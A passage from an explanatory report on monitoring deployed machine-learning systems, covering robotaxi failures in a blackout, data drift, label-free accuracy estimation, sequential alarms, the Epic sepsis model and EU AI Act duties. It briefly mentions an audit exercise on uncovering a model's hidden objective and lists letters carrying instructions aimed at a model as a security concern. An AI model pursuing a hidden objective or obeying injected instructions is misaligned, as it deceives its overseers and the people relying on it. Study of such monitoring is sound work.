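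Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but SFCTA reports that Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. The availability cost defined earlier would miss most of this harm, because it counts each rejected case separately and ignores the people stuck behind the car.

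The number of assistants helps explain the delays. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, about 70 are on duty at any time for the company's entire fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts that fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles.

Such a team can be large enough on ordinary days and far too small in a blackout, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose all 2,500 cars are on the road and each needs an assistant 2% of the time. If the requests are independent, about 50 cars need help at any moment, and the number rarely exceeds 70. If a blackout raises the share to 20% for 800 of the cars, those cars need 160 assistants, and the other 1,700 still need 34. Ordinary operation gives little warning of this, because the requests become dependent only during the blackout.

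The blocked cars also overloaded the people who were supposed to clear them. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Some robotaxis also blocked others. A Stanford CIS analysis notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car as independent.

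Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests, while CBS News attributes them to the cars losing contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Extra assistants would help with a surge in requests, but they can't reach a car that has no connection.

A lost connection may also explain the stoppage in Wuhan. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, 2026), a commentary published 100 days later, mentions several rear-end collisions and attributes the stoppage to a break in communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" response of stopping on the spot. Police have given no such detail about the cause, so the explanation remains uncertain. A Chinese draft standard completed in June 2026 would require automated vehicles to cope by themselves when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

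An operator can prepare for many units falling back at once by limiting how many units one event can affect. If 20% of the cars in a blackout need help, 70 free assistants helping one car each can cover an area with 350 cars. The operator could keep fewer cars than that in any area a single blackout could affect, or arrange backup assistants. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should make sure such backup exists.

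Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out. These measures only address power cuts, but other events can also affect many cars at once. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, July 2026) reported gridlock involving Waymo cars during the city's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

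### The pressure to loosen thresholds

Operators can shorten a queue by adding people or by deferring fewer cases, and deferring fewer is usually cheaper in the short run. In the earlier test on 1,000 letters, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 cut deferrals from 500 to 220 and raised accepted errors from 25 to 80. At 10,000 letters a day and five minutes per review, the lower threshold saves about 233 hours of review a day and adds 550 errors. If each review costs £2 and each error £20, the bank saves £5,600 a day on reviews but loses £11,000 to the added errors.

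The change could still look like a success to the review team's manager, because the savings appear in the staff budget the same day, while the errors show up weeks later as repeat complaints, if at all.

Loosening the threshold can also be correct, because a long queue raises the cost of each rejection. If that cost rises from £2 to £6 and an error still costs £20, the highest chance of error that Chow's rule accepts rises from 10% to 30%. The bank should then defer fewer letters, provided that it has measured both costs.

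Uber's one-second delay is a documented case of a company weakening a safety response because of false alarms. More recently, Waymo responded to the blackout by relaxing a burdensome check. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early deployment and is now refining them "to match our current scale". Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell the supervisors when it would increase its operational capacity.

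These two cases can't show how often operators give in to the pressure, and Waymo's change may well be an improvement. If the assistants almost always confirmed that a car could cross, the check prevented few errors and caused long delays. If they often told cars to wait, removing the check is riskier, especially in a blackout, when other drivers at the intersection are less predictable. Waymo could largely resolve this question by publishing how often the assistants told cars to wait.

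An operator can decide how to handle a queue before one forms. The bank could set a minimum threshold and let letters wait when the clerks fall behind. A robotaxi company can't leave cars waiting in the road, so it would need a rule for taking them out of service before the assistants fall behind.

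## Detecting change over weeks and months

Checks on single cases miss changes that appear only across many cases. Suppose the airline accepts pictures with a brightness between 0.20 and 0.70, and the average brightness falls from 0.50 in June to 0.35 in December. Almost every December picture passes, but the detector now works mostly in light that was rare in its training pictures. To notice this, the airline has to compare December's pictures as a group with an earlier group.

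Error rates can gradually rise in the same way. If the share of letters that the bank's model misfiles increases from 2% to 3%, there will be more misfiled letters, but they may look just like last month's.

Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, propose running monitors on several timescales at once. One checks the present output. Another checks a short window of recent outputs for patterns such as oscillation, and a third extrapolates the current trend to see whether it will soon cross a limit. A separate offline process collects data over longer periods, looks for drift and retunes the other monitors. They reason that a well-designed system can survive one wrong answer, but if a model stays wrong for a while, other faults have time to occur alongside its own.

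The only reported results are for the present-time monitor, which checked photographs of car-axle welds for blur and bad lighting. In an independent test on 11,000 pictures, it detected 90% to 100% of the degraded ones, depending on the fault, and 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. The design is sensible, but these results don't show how well the slower monitors work.

### Three kinds of drift

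Drift is a change after deployment in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. If x is an input and y is the correct answer, probability theory allows two ways of splitting up their joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Each kind of drift changes a different part.

| Kind | What changes | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | The inputs, p(x) | Customers start writing on their phones, so letters get shorter |
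| Label drift | The frequency of each outcome, p(y) | A price rise doubles the share of complaints about fees |
| Concept drift | The relation between them, p(y \| x) | The bank decides that disputed card payments now belong under "fraud" instead of "fees" |

Statisticians also use two stricter terms. *Covariate shift* means that p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same, and *label shift* means that p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same.

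The three kinds often occur together. Suppose a clinic's model answers "flu" whenever a patient has a fever. Fever occurs in 80% of patients with flu and 20% of patients without it. The table shows 1,000 patients in each season.

| | Flu and fever | Flu, no fever | Fever, no flu | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 80 | 20 | 180 | 720 |
| Winter | 240 | 60 | 140 | 560 |

This is a pure label shift, because the only underlying change is in the frequency of flu, which rose from 10% to 30%. As a result, the share of patients with a fever rose from 26% to 38%. The relation between fever and flu also changed, so a patient with a fever had a 31% chance of having flu in autumn and has a 63% chance in winter. The model's error rate is 20% in both seasons.

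Real changes often fit neither strict definition. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of an epidemic, which can change how common a disease is while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms.

Concept drift gets little attention in practice. Naveed and colleagues found that only two of the 94 sources in their 2026 review monitor it. One reason is that detecting it usually requires labels (the correct answers), which often arrive late or never. Their earlier review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), notes that when engineers have no labels, they use drift in the model's inputs and predictions as a stand-in for accuracy.

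### Measuring the distance between two batches

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is a common way to compare a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch. For each value x, it takes the share of each batch at or below x, and then finds the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_now(x)|

Suppose five reference pictures have brightness values of 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65, and five recent ones have 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.55.

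| Brightness x | Reference at or below x | Recent at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | 0% | 40% | 0.4 |
| 0.35 | 20% | 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | 20% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 0.42 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 40% | 80% | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 60% | 80% | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | 80% | 100% | 0.2 |
| 0.65 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The distance is 0.6, which is weak evidence of a change, because two batches of five from the same source differ by at least this much about 36% of the time. Larger batches make chance differences smaller. With n pictures in each batch, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the distance D exceeds roughly 1.36 · √(2 ÷ n), which is about 0.06 for 1,000 pictures and 0.006 for 100,000. A busy operator with large batches will detect differences too small to matter, and so has to decide how large a distance is worth investigating.

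*SafeML* (2020) builds a monitor from distances of this kind. During training, it stores the distribution of each input property for each class. In service, it buffers recent inputs until there are enough to compare, then measures how far each class's distributions have moved from the stored ones. The system keeps using the classifier if the distance is small, and switches to another method or alerts a person if it is large, for example by asking a driver to take over. The monitor does not need access to the classifier's internals, so an operator with only an interface could use it if the provider shared the training distributions.

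*SafeML* also turns the distances into estimates of accuracy, which are less convincing. These are results for three classifiers on a small artificial dataset, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and a combination of two other distances:

| Classifier | True average accuracy | Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 59% | 77% | 99% |
| Decision tree | 99% | 93% | 100% |
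| Random forest | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The linear classifier is barely better than guessing between the two classes, but it appears nearly perfect under the combined estimate. A distance between inputs measures how much the data has moved, but not whether the classifier was any good to begin with. The tests also used random splits of one dataset, so they included no drift over time.

### Harmless changes in the inputs

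An alarm about inputs can go off even when predictions haven't become worse. In the flu example, the winter patients trigger one although the model's error rate hasn't changed.

Podkopaev and Ramdas call such a shift benign. To show how benign and harmful shifts differ, they altered pictures of handwritten digits in several ways and tracked a network's errors. The only consistently harmful alteration was moving the digit within the picture, which a person would probably find the easiest to ignore. On a second dataset, of small colour photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently harmed the predictions. A monitor that measured how different the pictures looked could have ranked the harm from these changes in the wrong order.

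A shift can even help a model. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) simulated a change in the people covered by a US survey of medical spending. The model gave a range for each person's spending, and the ranges contained the true figure more often after the change, but a standard drift test still raised an alarm.

Input alarms are still useful because they are fast and need no labels. When one goes off, an operator can label some recent cases and check the results before deciding that the model has become worse.

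### Changes the inputs cannot show

Suppose the bank moves disputed card payments from "fees" to "fraud" and forgets to tell the model's provider. Customers write the same letters as before, and the model gives the same answers with the same confidence. If these letters make up 10% of the total and the model used to file them correctly, its error rate rises from 2% to 12%. A monitor that reads only the letters and the model's answers has the same data as it would have without the change, so no calculation on that data can detect the change.

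Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose an operator knows everything about the old inputs and their labels, and everything about the new inputs except their labels. The operator can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if a further assumption determines how those inputs relate to their labels. More of the same data can't replace that assumption. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about prediction sets. With more unlabelled inputs, an operator can describe the new inputs more precisely but still can't tell how the labels have changed.

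The choice of assumption can change the estimated error rate considerably. The clinic might have no test results for winter and know only that the share of patients with a fever has risen from 26% to 38%. If it assumes covariate shift, a patient with a fever still has a 31% chance of having flu, and the estimated error rate is 28%. If it assumes label shift, it infers that flu has become more common, and the estimated error rate is 20%. Both assumptions fit the observed fevers perfectly. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right in both situations.

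### Estimating accuracy without labels

Methods for estimating accuracy without labels therefore depend on an assumption, whether or not the operator knows what it is.

**Importance weighting** reuses old labelled cases and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Each case gets the weight

w(x) = p_now(x) ÷ p_ref(x)

In the flu example, patients with a fever get a weight of 0.38 ÷ 0.26 = 1.46, and the others get 0.62 ÷ 0.74 = 0.84. The weighted error rate is 28%, which would be correct under covariate shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimation methods commonly assume that only the inputs have shifted. That assumption is false here, so the clinic would investigate a deterioration that never happened.

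**Average confidence** estimates accuracy by averaging the model's own scores, so an average of 0.90 gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. This works if the scores are calibrated on the new data, which is hard to guarantee. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), models calibrated on their original data often lose that calibration when the inputs shift. The average may then overestimate accuracy, according to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026). Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates because the operator sees a healthy figure while the model gets worse.

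**Average thresholded confidence**, the method of Garg and colleagues, replaces the average with a count:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled test cases. The bank's was 20%.
2. Find the score below which 20% of those test cases fall. For the bank, this is a little under 0.70.
3. In service, count the share of new cases that score below it. If 26% of March's letters do, the estimated error rate for March is 26%.

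The scores no longer have to be calibrated, but the same threshold must still match the error rate after the shift. It matched closely enough across a wide range of image and text datasets that the estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues add that their method must still fail on some shifts, which follows from their proof.

A model can also fail on a rare class while its overall accuracy stays high, as with the chest X-rays earlier. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct the model's confidence separately for each class, because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. This also lets them estimate other measures, such as the share of diseased patients the model detects. They tested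 the method in 6,572 settings and report that it reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks compared with the best existing methods. The tests mainly covered changes in how the data was acquired, so the results are encouraging for a hospital that replaces its scanner but provide little evidence about how the method would perform if the disease itself changed.

An operator who can access a model only through its interface can use the two confidence methods if the interface returns confidence scores. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) notes that confidence-based methods need only the model's outputs, whereas other methods may require several models or changes to the model. Naveed and colleagues list the reliability of such proxies as an open problem. The most direct way to check a proxy is to label some recent cases.

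### What labels cost

The number of labels an operator needs depends on how small a change it wants to detect. To test whether an error rate has risen from p₀ to p₁, a standard approximation is

n = (z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z_α = 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and z_β = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes

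(0.230 + 0.144)² ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,400 labelled cases

Among 1,400 letters, the bank should expect 28 errors at the old rate and 42 at the new one. Either count typically varies by five or six by chance, so the bank needs a sample about this large to tell the two rates apart. It would raise the alarm at 37 errors.

| Error rate before | Error rate after | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 390 |
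| 2% | 3% | 1,400 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 5,200 |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 14,300 |

Detecting a rise in the error rate that is half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. Good models also need more labels to detect the same proportional increase, because their errors are rarer. A 50% increase takes about 1,400 labels to detect if the error rate starts at 2%, but 14,300 if it starts at 0.2%.

If a clerk can label a letter for £2, labelling all 1,400 costs £2,800, a small sum for a bank. The delay may matter more, because at 100 labels a week the sample takes 14 weeks to collect. If the model files 10,000 letters each working day, the extra percentage point of error produces about 7,000 more errors in that time.

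The bank must draw the sample at random from the letters it accepted. Clerks already label the letters that the model defers, but those are the uncertain ones, and the model's error rate on them could stay constant while its error rate on accepted letters doubles. In other applications, paying more does not produce labels sooner. A lender, for example, has to wait months or years to find out whether a borrower repays.

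### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The 5% in the sample-size formula applies to one test. If the bank runs a fresh test every week and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%

Retesting one growing sample after adding each week's labels also inflates the false-alarm rate, though by less because the tests share data. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a test designed for a 10% false-alarm rate. The rate was close to 10% when they tested once, but quickly rose above that when they tested continuously.

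The bank could make each weekly test stricter by dividing the 5% by 52. That controls false alarms for the year but makes real changes harder to detect, and it treats overlapping tests as if they had nothing in common. Sequential methods avoid this by using bounds that hold at every moment simultaneously. The procedure of Podkopaev and Ramdas works as follows:

1. Use labelled test cases to calculate an upper bound on the original error rate. Suppose the bank measures 20% on 1,000 letters and gets an upper bound of 22.5%.
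2. Choose how much worse the model may become before anyone has to act, for example 5 percentage points.
3. After each new label, calculate a lower bound on the current error rate. The method constructs this bound so that it is unlikely ever to exceed the true rate, however often the bank looks.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance, here 27.5%.

If the two bounds each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The procedure ignores harmless changes in the inputs because it tracks only errors. It also works when labels arrive late, although the alarm is then late too. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, smaller rises in error take longer to detect on average.

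When the error rate drifts, the procedure tracks its average since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent problem. Suppose the bank has labelled 10,000 letters with a 20% error rate, and the rate then doubles to 40%. The average reaches 27.5% only after the bank has labelled another 6,000 letters. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This replaces the limit on the probability of ever having a false alarm with a minimum average time between false alarms.

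### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Prinster and colleagues use a different sequential method, which works like a series of bets. When a labelled case arrives, the monitor ranks the model's error by size against its errors on earlier cases. It then converts the rank to a number p between 0 and 1, where a small p means an unusually large error. If nothing has changed, every value of p is equally likely.

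An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that p will be small. Each result multiplies the gambler's money by

1 − (p − 0.5)

A p of 0.1 multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. When all values of p are equally likely, the gambler can't expect to gain. The chance of ever turning £1 into £100 is then at most 1 in 100, so the monitor can raise an alarm at £100 with a false-alarm rate of no more than 1%. Fourteen values of 0.1 in a row would trigger the alarm. The actual monitor divides the money among several betting strategies, because the direction in which p will move can't be known in advance.

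Podkopaev and Ramdas object that ordinary monitors of this type react to any change, including a harmless one. *WATCH* partly answers this by running two monitors. One looks only at inputs. When it detects a change, the main monitor gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new inputs, so that a mild shift no longer looks surprising. The combination of alarms also suggests a cause:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Likely cause |
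|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A mild change in the inputs |
| Alarm | Alarm | A change in the inputs too extreme to adjust for |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept drift |

The diagnosis is less reliable when the inputs and the relation shift at the same time. Both monitors then raise an alarm, and the operator could mistake concept drift for an extreme change in the inputs.

In tests with a limit of 1% on false alarms, *WATCH* needed fewer labelled cases after a harmful change than a betting-based version of the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas:

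| Data | *WATCH* | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Both methods had a label for every case as soon as the model made its prediction. A hospital or lender would have to wait for labels, and that wait could easily outweigh the difference between the methods.

### When a warning changes the outcome

Labels can also mislead if people act on the model's predictions. For example, a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might flag 200 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and miss another 40 who develop it. Early treatment might then prevent half of the 60 cases.

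| | Treatment has no effect | Treatment prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 60 | 30 |
| Unflagged patients who develop sepsis | 40 | 40 |
| Share of warnings that look correct | 30% | 15% |
| Share of sepsis cases flagged | 60% | 43% |

The model makes the same predictions in both columns, but looks much worse when the treatment works. A sequential monitor would count the 30 prevented cases as errors and could raise an alarm because the treatment worked. Retraining on these records would be even worse, because the new model would learn that patients like those 30 are safe and might stop flagging them.

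Naveed and colleagues list the loss of labels through corrective action as a challenge of monitoring, and find that accounting for the effects of interventions remains an open problem. A hospital can record the model's predictions before launch without showing them to anyone, which gives a clean baseline but doesn't measure later drift. After launch, it could withhold some warnings at random, but doctors would rightly object if the warnings save lives. Withholding a few is usually acceptable for less serious decisions, such as which customers to call about a late payment.

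### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a US supplier of hospital record software, sold a proprietary sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals used. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63 at Michigan, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

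| Result at the alarm threshold | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model flagged the stay | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Flagged stays with sepsis | 843 (12% of flagged stays) |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |

This result doesn't prove that the model had drifted, because it may never have worked as well at Michigan as in Epic's tests, which used other hospitals and a different definition of sepsis. The hospital needed local labels to discover the gap, whatever its cause.

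The pandemic then caused a change that was visible without labels. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that total alerts rose by 43% around the arrival of the first COVID-19 patients, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. COVID-19 patients were very ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified, but the count alone can't show how many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

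Doctors' actions also raised the model's apparent accuracy, whereas the prevented cases had lowered it. The model's inputs included signs that doctors already suspected an infection, such as orders for antibiotics, so some of its warnings gave them no new information. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) counted only the scores from before doctors had recognised the illness, and found that the model did about as well as guessing.

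In October 2022, STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed the inputs and the definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to tune the model on their own patients' data before using it.

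## How operators organise monitoring and what regulators require

Before Michigan's hospital could switch off its sepsis model, people there had to notice the alerts, judge them spurious and have the authority to act. An operator has to assign these responsibilities before an alarm goes off, and some regulators now require operators to do so.

### One alarm, from threshold to rollback

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. A hypothetical alarm at the bank illustrates each stage. The bank uses its letter-sorting model through a provider's interface. The model handles 10,000 letters a day and normally defers 15% of them to clerks. One Monday, the provider replaces the model without telling its customers.

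| Stage | Owner | Log entry | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Head of complaints | "Normal deferral rate 15%. Alarm if outside 12–18% for two working days." | Which changes deserve an investigation |
| Observe | Software engineer | Each letter's number, category, confidence score and model name | What to store, and for how long |
| Detect | Engineer who maintains the monitor | "Monday 9%, Tuesday 9%. Limit crossed." | None, because the rule already exists |
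| Notify | Engineer on call | "Alarm received Tuesday, 18:10. Passed to analyst." | Whether it can wait until morning |
| Analyse | Data analyst | "24 of 400 accepted letters wrong, 8 expected. Old test letters get new answers." | Whether there is harm, and what caused it |
| Respond | Head of complaints | "Previous version restored Wednesday, 17:00. Test answers back to normal." | Whether to roll back, defer more letters or stop |

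This alarm concerns a fall in deferrals. The clerks receive 600 fewer letters a day, which saves 50 hours of work, but the new model may be more confident without being more accurate. To check, the analyst draws 400 accepted letters at random and has clerks label them, which takes about 33 hours. They find 24 errors, whereas the old error rate of 2% would give 8.

The 24 errors show the harm but not its cause. Customers may be writing different letters, or someone at the bank may have changed the software around the model. The bank therefore keeps 500 old letters with known categories and regularly runs them through the model. These letters never change, and the bank's change log has no entries for that week, so the analyst suspects the provider.

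Rolling back the model doesn't correct the letters it has already misfiled. The model accepted about 27,300 letters in three days, and at an error rate of 6%, about 1,640 of them are in the wrong category. The bank can run all 27,300 through the old version and have clerks read the ones that the two versions classify differently. If no old version were available, clerks would need 833 hours to read a single day's letters. The bank has about 126 hours of clerks' time a day, so it needs to decide in advance which letters can wait.

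Naveed and colleagues find that software already does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still choose the metrics and investigate the alarms. The automated responses in their sources mainly block forbidden content or retrain the model. Neither would help the bank, because a wrong category is not forbidden content and the bank cannot retrain the model. Naveed and colleagues propose a catalogue that matches causes with responses, including rollback and switching to another model. Software would at first only recommend a response, later carry it out with a person's approval, and act alone only after its choices had proved correct.

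When the review queue grows, the head of complaints may widen the limits to save money. The log records who changed them and when, so someone can later compare the saving with the extra errors.

### What the provider knows and what the operator knows

Investigating an alarm often requires information from both the provider and the operator. The provider knows what data it used for training, when it changed the model and whether other customers have reported the same fault, while the operator knows what it uses the model for and can eventually find out whether the answers were right.

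In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe both sides of this problem. They cite an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. They also cite an index of developers' transparency, according to which developers do not know how their models are used unless the companies deploying them pass that information on.

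Sharing more information is difficult for both the bank and the provider. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data, which a company cannot legally share without consent. The bank's complaint letters are full of such data, so the bank could instead send the provider error counts for each category or artificial letters that reproduce the fault. The provider also has reasons to withhold information, such as trade secrets and the legal risk of disclosing its training data.

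A contract can settle some of this in advance. The bank can ask for notice of model changes, a test period with each new version and a named contact for faults, and promise error reports in return. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, in which case it has to detect changes itself.

### Silent model updates

Any new version of a model invalidates the operator's old measurements, as with the runway detector. An unannounced one is harder to handle because nothing visibly breaks. The interface still works, and the answers still have the right format. Participants at the NIST workshops listed rapid vendor releases among the obstacles to monitoring.

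The fixed set of 500 letters is a cheap defence. Suppose the old model got 10 wrong and the new one gets 25 wrong. The comparison is more informative than the two totals because the letters are the same. The new model corrects 5 of the old errors and makes 20 new ones, so 25 letters changed between right and wrong. If the two versions were equally good, each of these changes would be as likely to go one way as the other. The chance of 20 or more going the wrong way would be

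P(X ≥ 20), with 25 fair coin tosses ≈ 0.2%

The bank could run this test overnight, without waiting for new labels. It should first run the set several times on an unchanged model, because a language model may answer the same letter differently from one run to the next.

The test covers only the kinds of letters in the set. If the new model does worse on complaints about a mortgage the bank launched last month, 500 letters from last year won't reveal it. The bank therefore has to add recent letters regularly, while keeping enough of the old ones for comparison. It should also keep the set out of the provider's training data if the contract allows, since a model trained on those letters could do well on them but badly on others.

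Some providers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which is often called pinning. This lets the bank test a new version before switching to it, instead of being updated without notice. Providers eventually retire old versions, so the bank can stay on one or return to it only for a limited time. The provider may also change a filter or other software around the pinned model, so the bank should keep running its test letters.

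### What NIST found about current practice

In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues combined the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers and sorted the material into six categories. For the bank, these might mean:

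| Category | What the bank could monitor |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of letters in the wrong category |
| Operations | Delays and failed requests |
| Human factors | Whether clerks accept wrong suggestions |
| Security | Letters with instructions aimed at the model |
| Compliance | Whether the bank meets its legal duties on complaints |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of customers get slower answers |

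Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have underexplored human factors. The balance of comments also depends on who came to the workshops, so it is only weak evidence of how much each problem matters.

Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even common terms for monitoring are still "nascent". Participants asked who should monitor a system and who should repair it after an incident. One complained that the plan for responding to an anomaly was unclear. In the six-stage process, that participant's organisation would have reached "notify" with nobody responsible for the next stage.

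NIST's report documents experts' views and does not measure how common each problem is. It focuses on generative AI, and the methods for simpler systems are older and better established. Gauci (2026), a lawyer, overstates the report's term "nascent" in his commentary *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* when he reads it as a finding that no validated methods exist. His practical concern is still reasonable, because the AI Act requires monitoring while many of the methods are still developing.

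### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act's main monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems. A model that scores people's creditworthiness is normally high-risk, but one that only sorts complaint letters probably is not. The Act uses "operator" to cover providers, deployers, importers and others. Within that group, a lender that uses a credit model has the duties of a deployer.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
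|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to risks and monitoring |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, control input quality, monitor the system and keep logs |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |

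The duty on input data applies only as far as the deployer controls that data. If the lender's staff enter applicants' incomes, the lender must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The people overseeing the system need training and the authority to act, including to stop the system.

If the lender has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. It must also tell the provider immediately about any serious incident. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law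 firm Osborne Clarke. Unlawful discrimination by a credit model could therefore count as a serious incident. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Under the Act, some financial firms, such as banks, can meet the duty to monitor by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, so they do not have to build a second monitoring process for the same model.

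Few of these duties apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act to postpone them. Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 12, 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems embedded in products.

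The date for Article 72 is less clear because the article belongs to a part of the Act that the law delaying the Act doesn't mention. Digital Policy Alert concludes that providers of AI in certain regulated products have had to monitor their systems and report serious incidents since 2 August 2026. On that reading, the delaying law brought one duty forward. But Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in the postponed part. A provider could argue that its product is not yet high-risk, so Article 72 doesn't yet apply to it.

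The content of the provider's monitoring plan is also unsettled. The earlier wording of Article 72 made the plan part of the system's technical documentation and required the Commission to adopt a template by 2 February 2026. The Commission then proposed dropping the compulsory common plan, according to a European Parliament summary. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on post-market monitoring, according to IPEX, a platform where EU parliaments exchange documents.

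The Act offers only partial protection against silent updates. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An update that makes a credit model slightly worse for one group of applicants might not have either effect, or the provider might have planned for it, so the lender still needs its own fixed test set.

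### Aviation, medical devices and banking

Sector regulators divide the work differently:

| | Aviation | Medical devices in the US | Banking in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is monitored | Inputs, outputs and internal state in flight, and safety data afterwards | Performance, malfunctions and injuries | How the bank uses the model, and predictions against outcomes |
| By whom | Supplier builds the monitors, and airline reports problems | Mainly the manufacturer, with some reports from hospitals | The bank, even if it bought the model |
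| What follows a breach | Investigation and, if necessary, a binding order to fix or stop using the equipment | Correction or recall, and possible enforcement | Restriction, adjustment or replacement of the model |

#### Aviation

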